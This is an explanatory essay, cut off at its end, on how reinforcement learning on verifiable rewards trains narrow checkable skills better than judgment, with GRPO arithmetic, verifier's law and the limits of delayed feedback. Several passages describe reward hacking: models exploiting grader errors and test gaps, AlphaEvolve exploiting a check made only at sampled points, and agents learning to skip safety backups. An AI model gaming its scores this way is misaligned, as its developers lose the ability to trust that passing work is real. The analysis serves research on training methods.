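# Why reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards favors narrow skills over judgment

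## What this training method is, and the claim about skill and judgment

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task, its attempts are scored by a program or against an answer key, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers have used the method heavily since 2024, first on mathematics and programming and later on long computer tasks, and models have become very good at such work. But because the method depends on quick checks, it should most improve the abilities that quick checks can measure. Whether an action was wise usually becomes clear late, only in rare cases, or never, so there is a case for expecting judgment to lag behind.

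### How a reasoning model is made

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer collects an enormous body of text and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six fully open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining took most of the computing power and gave the models most of their knowledge. It is a form of imitation, so it tends to produce a model that writes what people write, at about their level.

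Reinforcement learning trains the model to score well instead of to imitate examples. The model gets a problem and writes out its working (the "chain of thought"), then an answer.

A programming exercise might ask a model to write a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings. The exercise comes with a dozen tests, each an input with a known correct output. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program then runs all eight against the tests. If three pass every test, they score 1 and the other five score 0.

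The next move is to compare each attempt with the rest of its group. In the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), called group relative policy optimization, attempt *i* with score $r_i$ receives an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing solution gets roughly +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing solutions somewhat more probable and the failing ones less so. To keep the adjustment small, it caps how much credit one update can give for changing an attempt's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

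A rare success gets a larger advantage. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the exercise. Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces an unnecessary detour in a passing solution along with everything else.

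Eight is a realistic group size. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used eight attempts per prompt. DeepSeek used sixteen to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Apart from a required answer format, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

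The step can only reinforce something the model has already produced, and researchers disagree about how much new ability this can create. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. Models without the extra training often narrow or close the gap when they get equally many tries, but some longer training runs have reportedly produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original model does not reach. On either view, the model has to succeed occasionally, and a program must detect when it does.

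### Verifiers and reward models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier such as a test suite, a proof checker or an answer key checks the model's answers. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that changed one part of an existing procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its predictions serve as the score. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

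The idea was hardly new. Nathan Lambert, a member of that team, writes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that updating a model based on whether its answer is correct is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that some setups give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed.

Replacing the reward model with a verifier matters because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score. A reward model only approximates what people like, and over a few thousand rounds of optimization the model being trained will learn to exploit its errors. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. To avoid it, DeepSeek's team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. They used them for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement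 learning stage, because they found that more steps could lead to hacking. The Allen Institute's team added a reward model's scores to the verifier's and got noisier results than with the verifier alone.

Verifiers can also reward bad work. A test suite with a gap will pass some bad programs, and training will teach the model to exploit the gap. But a developer can inspect a test and fix it, which is much harder to do with a reward model trained to approximate taste.

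Automatic checks also save time and money. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if a human has to check every attempt, the number of attempts is limited by how much time and money the developer can spend on grading. With automatic checks, the main limit is computing power. At one minute per attempt, grading DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts would have taken one full-time human grader about 44 years.

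### From exam questions to long jobs

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought. It averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME exams, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The same announcement included an early hint that the gains were uneven. Human raters preferred o1-preview, the early release, to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks.

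DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025. By the end of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Karpathy said it gave so much capability per dollar that developers used computing power for it that they had meant for pretraining.

Meanwhile the tasks got longer. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, running commands, searching or clicking, and sees the results as it goes. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) described codex-1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to run tests repeatedly until they pass. The verifier for such a model has to examine the state of a computer, not just an answer. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, sets out the minimum: a fixed starting state, a finished state that the task's generator can reach, and a program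 that returns 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state. Meeting this minimum shows only that the program agrees with one reference solution. The program may still not check what the instruction requires, so the UI-Mate developers test and repair it in a separate stage.

This is laborious. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, concludes that verifying what an agent did is often the main obstacle, ahead of raw capability. Developers have built a lot of infrastructure to deal with the problem. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a single DeepSeek cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (sealed-off practice computers) at once.

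*Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model from July whose training included agent episodes of up to a million tokens. The model performs at frontier level on long coding and agent work, and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the paper's comparison. The largest K2-Horizon model, from November 2026, ranks first or second on most agent and coding tests against four open rivals, and its main weakness is expert-level science.

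### Skill, foresight and judgment

Suppose a company wants an agent to change its customer database. The database stores each customer's full name in one column, but the new billing software needs first and last names separately. Programmers call this kind of change a migration.

Writing the migration takes *skill*, meaning the ability to produce a result that meets a stated, checkable goal. Within minutes, a program can check whether the script runs on a copy of the database and whether every name arrives in the right place. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of migrations in the way described above.

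Now suppose that the migration locks the table for twenty minutes, during which nobody can place an order, and that the marketing department has a mailing job that still reads the old column and will fail next Tuesday. Predicting these problems is an example of *consequence evaluation*, or foresight, which means estimating what an action will cause, including side effects and late effects. A trial run on a copy will quickly show how long the lock lasts. The mailing job's failure is harder to check for because the job is outside the sandbox and breaks days later, and the person who finds it broken may never connect it with the migration.

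*Judgment* is deciding well under uncertainty, which includes choosing goals, valuing outcomes, and knowing when to hold back or ask. Suppose an agent must decide whether to run a risky operation tonight. Waiting would delay the billing launch by a week, but the one engineer who knows how to restore a backup is on holiday. Even a perfect forecast would not settle the decision, because someone must still weigh a week's delay against a small chance of serious failure, and decide whether the agent should make this choice or ask a human. Judgment is hard to score. If the agent goes ahead and nothing breaks, it may have been lucky, and nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out.

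Developers move the borders between these categories. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model in five domains, one of which was instruction following with abstention, that is, declining to answer. Knowing when to decline is part of judgment by the definition above. But if the author of a question knows that it has no answer, a program can check whether the model declined, so this small part of judgment can be trained too.

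### The claim, and two questions that test it

The claim that RLVR favors narrow skill over judgment rests on three premises.

1. Judgment gets less direct training signal than skill does. A test suite scores the migration script, and nothing comparable scores the decision to run it. A rule of thumb known as verifier's law ties how easily AI can be trained on a task to how easily the task can be checked.
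2. Gains on checkable tasks transfer to judgment only partly. (Transfer means improvement on tasks that were not in the training.)
3. The substitutes for real outcomes are weaker teachers than the outcomes would be. These include AI graders working from a written list of criteria, and simulated worlds in which consequences arrive quickly.

The argument depends on all three. If practice on code and proofs made models wise in general, it would not matter that nobody can grade wisdom. Likewise, if a developer had a good enough simulation of the company, including the mailing job, they could train the decision directly.

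*DeepSeek-R1* supports the first and last premises, as things stood in January 2025. Its conclusion predicts that machines will surpass people on tasks that a verifier can evaluate, and calls other tasks, such as writing, an open challenge. It also lists software engineering as a weakness, because evaluating each attempt took so long that the team had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it. Only four months later, OpenAI described an agent trained on that kind of work. Slow feedback in that case was an engineering problem, and some of what makes judgment hard to score may be one too. But faster computers seem unlikely to shorten the wait when a judgment can be scored only after future events.

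The claim can mean that judgment lags behind skill, or that the lag grows as training continues. These are different. If both could be measured on comparable scales, skill might go from 60 to 80 over a year while judgment went from 40 to 65. Judgment would still lag, but the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to 15. The three premises, if true, support the first version but don't show the second. That would require a further premise, that each additional round of training adds more to skill than to judgment. This premise could be false even if the other three are true, for instance because developers run short of checkable tasks worth training on and turn their effort elsewhere.

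In a 2025 essay, Toner asks where besides mathematics and coding developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much improvement in the automatically graded areas will carry over to everything else. The first question concerns the training signal and its substitutes, and the second concerns transfer. Toner was asking about the pace of AI progress in general, and thought rapid progress would continue only if the answer to at least one question was quite favorable for developers. The claim about judgment holds only if both answers are unfavorable for judgment.

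Toner's best guess was that automatic grading would reach some further domains, though only a small share of what people want from AI. The guess was also that the resulting models would generalize well enough to become excellent at much more after training on small hand-made datasets, which might mean hundreds or thousands of examples per domain. If that is right, the shortage of training signal for judgment matters much less than it seems to, because a few thousand well-chosen decisions would replace millions of graded attempts, although someone would still have to know which decisions were good.

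## Which tasks can be checked quickly, and why consequences usually cannot

A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that such differences largely determine what AI learns to do well. The difference varies a lot between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. One of Wei's worst cases is a diet of only bison and broccoli. It is easy to propose, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

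### Verifier's law

The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this rule of thumb verifier's law. How easy the training is depends on how fully the task has five properties.

1. *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. *Speed*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. *Scalability*: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. *Low noise*: the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
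5. *Continuous reward*: the check ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

A fast and accurate check lets a developer make many adjustments to a model's weights, each based on a lot of information. The fifth property, a graded score, is the easiest to do without. Most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, but as Wei points out, averaging the marks over many questions produces a graded score.

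The evidence for the law is thinner than its name suggests. Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. But Wei also says that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular. If so, hardly anyone measures progress on hard-to-check tasks, and outsiders would have difficulty telling whether there has been any.

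Whether a task seems checkable depends partly on how good the models are. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong essay, describes an experiment in which twelve models spanning three years of development attempted to reproduce the same piece of research. Measured on a finer scale, their results followed a steady trend that was visible years before the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The earliest models came nowhere near a correct result, so there would have been nothing in their work to score, and people could easily have concluded that nobody could verify the task.

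In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy proposed a similar rule, that older software automated what people could specify, while AI automates what people can verify. He argued that an AI can practice a task only if the environment is *resettable* (a new attempt can start), *efficient* (many attempts are possible) and *rewardable* (an automatic process can score each attempt).

The second and third conditions overlap with Wei's list, but the first adds the requirement that every attempt start from the same point. Reinforcement learning needs this because it compares several attempts at one problem. If the third attempt at a database migration ran on a copy that the second attempt had already damaged, comparing their scores would mean little.

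Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks are mathematics, code and increasing the time people spend watching videos. A video site can measure viewing time exactly and train a system to increase it, whether or not viewers are glad afterwards. A verifiable goal can therefore be trained for even if it is not a good goal. Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Models have to rely on imitation for these tasks, or generalize from what they did practice.

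### Five tasks compared

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, the best-known AI system for engineering design, which is one of the five tasks below. A user describes a problem and supplies an evaluation function, code that runs any proposed solution and returns a score. The system starts from a few simple programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, the evaluation function scores the new versions, and the highest scorers go into the next round. AlphaEvolve is a search method rather than RLVR because it improves the programs and not the language model's weights, but both methods need a trustworthy automatic score.

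Wei says that a typical AlphaEvolve problem, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, has all five properties. The other ratings in the table come from applying the definitions to each task. The table also includes a column for Karpathy's reset condition.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward | Resettable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
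| Writing a function that has tests | Yes | Seconds | Yes | If the tests are thorough | Share of tests passed | Yes |
| Writing an exploit in a test environment | Yes | Success shows at once | Yes | Yes | Mostly pass or fail | Yes |
| Engineering design with a simulator | Once someone has chosen the measure | Seconds to hours | Yes | If the simulator is accurate | Yes | Yes |
| Making a dated forecast | If the question is precise | Days to years | Yes, but every score has to wait | One outcome reveals little | Yes | No |
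| Deciding whether to release a tool that might be misused | No | Months, years or never | No | No | No agreed scale | No |

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw in software. To test whether a model can produce one, a developer can plant a secret on a practice machine and have a program check whether the model obtained it, which leaves little room for dispute about the result.

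The defender's task is much harder to check than the attacker's. One demonstration proves that a program has a flaw, but to prove that it has none, someone must rule out every possible attack. Predictions about consequences are often hard to check for the same reason. A single test could confirm that a migration will break the mailing job, but confirming that it will break nothing means checking everything it might touch, including systems that nobody thought to list.

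AlphaEvolve's results are roughly what verifier's law predicts. One program it found for scheduling work in Google's data centers recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of Google's AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The logistics firm FM Logistic used it to improve routes that were already heavily optimized, saving over 15,000 kilometers of travel a year.

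The speed requirement seems to be loosening. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed checks that ran in twenty minutes or less on one processor, and it used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples, and its checks can run for hours on many processors in parallel. Presumably a developer can use slower checks when each attempt is more likely to be useful. Still, checking a forecast about next year's election takes thousands of times longer.

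Forecasts do well on two of the columns. A precise question has an answer everyone will accept, and the Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) gives a graded result. A forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. But neither score shows whether 70% was the right number, because establishing that takes many forecasts.

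The release decision scores poorly in every column. Suppose a company has built a tool that finds flaws in other people's software. Defenders could use it to repair their programs, and criminals could use it to break in. The company can't take the tool back once people have copies. It will never have a complete count of the break-ins the tool enabled or of those it prevented, and even with both counts, reasonable people could disagree about whether the release was worth it.

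### Measurable design and design judged by taste

Good scores on the table's third row depend on choosing what to measure, which can be difficult even in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, in which the choice of verifier strongly affected the results. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch would give no credit for a near miss, so the team used a score based on the distances between them. The search then went faster and produced better results.

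Other verifiers could be exploited. Some problems require a function to stay positive everywhere, but a program may check it only at a finite set of points, so the function can fall below zero between them. The system found and exploited gaps like this, a form of reward hacking. AlphaEvolve also always performed much better when its user was a specialist in the problem.

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems came down to finding bounds on some number, so the goal was fairly clear. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes a slower process. Subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide the system to valid solutions. Working out what they wanted took a kind of judgment from the experts, who often learned it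 only by seeing what the system did with their previous attempt to describe it.

Some design goals cannot be measured. A program can check whether a circuit still gives the right outputs with fewer parts, but it has more difficulty judging whether a software library is pleasant to use, or whether the people who inherit a system will be able to change it in five years. Google DeepMind counts it as a significant advantage that engineers can read and debug the scheduling program AlphaEvolve found and predict its behavior, but a measure of recovered computing power would not include these qualities. Developers can add proxies, such as the length of the code or the number of connections between its parts, but then the model learns to satisfy the proxies.

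### Costly answers and missing answers

The phrase "hard to verify" covers at least two situations with different prospects, though people tend to treat them as one.

In one kind of hard-to-check task, a correct answer exists but takes a lot of time or money to get. A security specialist might need a week to examine a program properly, and a trial of Wei's bison diet would need thousands of participants and a long time. Funding and better tools can make such answers easier to get. Software engineering had this problem in early 2025, but it soon became easier to check.

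On other questions, people would still disagree after seeing all the facts. One example is how much privacy a city should give up for a given reduction in crime. Spending more would let a developer collect more opinions, but it wouldn't produce a correct answer to grade a model against. The developer can train the model to match one group's opinions, but this teaches it what the group prefers, not whether those preferences are wise.

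AI will probably master tasks whose answers take a lot of work to check long before it masters tasks with no agreed answer. Important decisions often involve both. In the release example, the number of break-ins is a fact that takes a lot of work to establish, while how much a break-in at a hospital should count against a thousand repaired flaws elsewhere is a question of values.

One way around the problem is to put the fuzzy work inside a larger task with a clear goal. *benchmarking real work*, another LessWrong essay, proposes testing models this way. An agent with an ambitious research goal has to set priorities and manage resources, so its success partly reflects how well it did those things. The essay concedes that such tests could be very expensive. The method also works only if success at the larger goal can be measured clearly, and the final score does not show which of the agent's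 many decisions helped.

### Why consequences fail the test

Real-world consequences have serious defects as a source of training data, even though they eventually show whether a decision was good and people do learn from them. For example, a factory that picks an unreliable supplier will at some point run out of parts, and its managers will notice.

Consequences are hard to check partly because they take time to appear. If a company publishes its flaw-finding tool on a model's advice, the effects will spread over months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The developer also can't repeat the decision from the same starting point, as it could with a task that runs on a copied database, because it can't copy the customers, criminals and competitors who will react.

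A less obvious problem is that nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If the company publishes the tool and forty break-ins follow, whether that is a bad result depends on how many would have happened anyway. When a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, DeepSeek's method can compare each attempt's score with the group's average. A real decision is made only once, so its score is the average, and the difference of zero provides no training signal. Other training methods use an estimate of what would normally have happened, but for a novel decision that estimate may be little better than a guess.

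People also have trouble checking the consequences of their decisions. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, and so can't learn from experience whether the test is turning away good people. The paper also discusses the "hot stove" effect, in which someone avoids an option after one bad experience and never finds out that it usually works. In both cases, a decision not to act prevents the person from getting evidence that it was too cautious, and this often happens when people decide to hold back.

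Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician with a reputation for detecting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and the predictions always came true because the examination was spreading the disease. A system that scored predictions against outcomes would have given this physician a perfect score.

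Rewarding outcomes can also teach an agent to skip precautions against rare failures. If a risky operation goes wrong once in five hundred attempts, an agent that runs it without a backup will nearly always succeed, and training will reinforce the omission. An agent that spends an extra hour on a backup gets the same score, or a lower one if time counts. The backup leads to a higher score only when the operation fails, and most training runs on such a task might contain very few failures. To score the decision itself, a grader would have to estimate the risk beforehand, which requires the foresight that the training was supposed to produce.

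### When people develop good judgment

Psychologists have studied for decades when experience improves judgment, and their answers resemble verifier's law. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgment exists but develops only under particular conditions.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is the best-known statement of those conditions. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, run through it mentally and act, often very well. Kahneman had once assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, and felt certain of each assessment even though results from the officer school showed that they had almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein concluded that people can acquire reliable intuition if the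 environment contains regular cues to what will happen and they have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by how well their experts performed. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. An auditor might handle accounts receivable expertly but be much weaker at noticing signs of fraud.

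The claim about RLVR predicts a similar uneven pattern for AI. Kahneman and Klein note that financial analysts and psychotherapists may get ample feedback on short-term tasks, while the feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at the short-term tasks can make them overconfident about their long-term judgments. People who succeed by luck are also prone to an illusion of skill, as many examples from the financial industry show.

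The research also suggests that some judgment can be trained. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. They were judging under uncertainty, but the infections had real warning signs and the nurses had plenty of cases to learn from. People can also learn when chance affects the results. The better poker player often loses a hand, but players see so many hands that they still develop skill. This suggests that AI judgment should improve wherever developers can find frequent decisions with prompt and accurate feedback.

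Some consequences may be nearly unpredictable for anyone because they don't meet the first condition, regular cues. Kahneman and Klein give long-term political forecasts as an example, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. Without regularities to learn, more feedback would not help, and it would be unfair to blame a training method for a model's failure to foresee such events.

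Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgments with mechanical ones such as statistical formulas. The mechanical judgments did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Formulas can detect weak cues and apply them consistently, even where feedback is too noisy for people to learn much. But building one requires a measurable outcome, many similar cases and roughly stable conditions. Lenders have all of these for personal loans, where algorithms have largely replaced loan officers, but a company deciding whether to release a new kind of tool has none of them.

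### Preparing the check in advance

Wei points out that people can often make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. With an answer key, checking the answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, a computer can check any number of solutions quickly. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would confirm many correct answers, but someone would still have to look up the obscure ones.

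Hogarth and colleagues similarly recommend building kind environments for people, where feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to the action. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, participants who watched a chance process produce one outcome after another then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong.

The same approach could turn part of the migration example into a checkable task. Engineers could search the company's systems for every job that reads the old column, put copies of those jobs in the sandbox and set its clock forward a week. The mailing job would then fail within minutes, and a developer could use the environment for thousands of training attempts. But if the engineers overlook a spreadsheet that someone in accounting updates from the database every quarter, a model can break it and still earn full marks.

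The closest thing to an answer key for the release decision is a record of earlier releases and what followed them. Such a record would be useful, but each entry would cover only the option the company chose, and there would be no misuse to record for tools that companies decided not to release.

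## How late and rare feedback reduces what a model can learn

If a developer accepted the wait and trained a model on real consequences, the amount the model learned from each outcome would depend on how the training update uses a score. That amount can mostly be calculated with arithmetic.

### The update, symbol by symbol

RLVR usually works by *policy gradient*. The "policy" is the set of probabilities with which the model picks each next token, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that good attempts become more likely. For one prompt and a group of $G$ attempts, that direction is

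$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, as before: its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- $T_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$.
- $a_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the prompt plus everything the model wrote before that token.
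- $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$ is the probability the model gave to that token at that point.
- $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest.

This is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The full version adds the cap on each update, the penalty for drift, and an average over the length of each attempt. GRPO's predecessor trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing power.

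*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives a limitation of the method from general policy gradient theory. The method computes one advantage for each attempt, so every token in that attempt receives the same credit.

### When every attempt gets the same score

As in the calendar exercise, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. *ExTra* (2026) proves that in this case only the penalty for drift, if the developer uses one, still affects the weights.

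How often this happens depends on how often the model succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the eight attempts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$. That is under 1% at a 50% success rate but about 92% at a 1% success rate, where a hundred attempts yield roughly one group the model can learn from. Larger groups help, but even the 64 attempts per question that DeepSeekMath used would leave about 53% of groups with nothing to compare at a 1% success rate.

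Developers can reduce the training effort wasted on groups of attempts that all get the same score. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several methods, including one that finds these groups and resamples them, and another that predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a useful measure to track during training, the share of prompts whose attempts differ in score. These methods shift effort to tasks the model can learn from, but they can't help much with tasks on which it almost never succeeds.

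Information theory gives a more general version of the same point. The information in a pass/fail result is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $H$ is the average surprise, in bits. A result that could equally well go either way carries one bit. A result that the success rate already makes nearly certain carries almost nothing.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with identical scores | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
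|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.0015 | 680 |

Showing the model a correct answer gives it more information the less likely it was to produce that answer itself. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer, seeing it provides about 10 bits, while a pass/fail result at that success rate provides 0.011 bits on average. A model that is bad at a task therefore learns more from imitation than from reinforcement learning, which is one reason developers train on worked examples first and start reinforcement learning once the model succeeds reasonably often.

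The table is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time also gets 0.011 bits per attempt. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to be cautious. An agent's owner may care mostly about whether it causes serious damage once in a thousand jobs or once in ten thousand, and pass/fail scores provide the least information at those rates.

### Ord's estimates, and depth without breadth

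These figures are in bits per attempt, and attempts have become very long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much a model can learn per token.

In pretraining, a model predicts each token and is then shown the correct one. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model could learn at most that much from each token. Text becomes fairly predictable once a model has trained on a lot of it, so Ord puts the limit for most of pretraining at about 3 bits per token.

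Ord estimates that reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems provides less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens, because DeepSeek's first reasoning model wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and then received one score. For long agent tasks, the estimate is less than 1 bit per million tokens. This second estimate relies on a guess about how many tokens OpenAI's o3 wrote on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, but it no longer seems extreme, since Kimi K3's training included episodes of up to a million tokens.

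So the gap per token is at least 30,000-fold for long reasoning and about three-million-fold for long agent tasks. Ord cautions that these ratios compare the most a model could learn from each source, and it may learn less from either. A lot of internet text is also worth very little (Ord's example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board), whereas knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful.

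Ord guesses that reinforcement learning has produced such good models despite so little feedback because it gives depth without breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems far surpassed people at particular Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Pretraining was much broader, because models trained on thousands of subjects besides the ones developers had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. Ord expects that as reinforcement learning takes over, models will keep getting much better at what developers train them on, but unexpected improvements in other areas will become rarer.

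Ord's idea is a hypothesis with little direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which the model gets five tries to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests, as one possible explanation, that recent training may not have focused on this unusual setup. That fits Ord's idea, but it is only one test.

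Ord's November 2025 follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, links the low information rate to the computing power that training needs. On OpenAI's published curves for o1 and o3, raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or about 100 times as much thinking when answering. The curves come from two models and mostly one exam, and the poor scaling could have a cause other than scarce information. Later training methods may also get more from the same computing power.

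### Slow outcomes and rare disasters

Ord's comparison counts tokens. For real consequences the calendar matters more.

A ten-minute test run back to back can finish 52,560 times in a year, while a six-month trial can finish only twice. A developer could collect more outcomes by running thousands of six-month trials at once, but each round in which the model acts and training corrects it would still take six months. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds, which would take 72 days at ten minutes each and 5,200 years at six months each. A strong model may need far fewer rounds to learn something useful, but even ten six-month rounds would take five years.

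By the time a six-month outcome arrives, other training will have changed the model. The formula assumes that the current model made the attempts, so learning from an older version's attempts can make training unstable unless the developer corrects for the difference.

Rare outcomes cause trouble even when they are quick. Take a disaster that strikes once in 10,000 episodes. To see it at least once with 95% probability, a developer needs $n$ episodes such that

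$$1-(1-0.0001)^n=0.95$$

which gives $n\approx 30{,}000$. On average, that many episodes will contain three disasters. In groups of eight they make 3,750 groups, of which about three contain any difference in score (assuming that everything else goes well).

Even then, the feedback shows only that something went wrong. Suppose a precaution halves the risk, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a developer would need about 470,000 episodes with the precaution and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the 5% significance level. Together, that is over a sixth of all the attempts in R1-Zero's training, for a single precaution. Policy-gradient training has to detect the same small difference amid the same random variation, even though it doesn't run significance tests.

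If developers know which disaster to guard against, they can simulate it as often as they like, which brings the success rate back to the useful middle of the table. They do roughly the same with mathematics when they select problems of the right difficulty. Outside a simulation, they can't control how often a careless decision ends badly.

### Why an early decision is hard to credit

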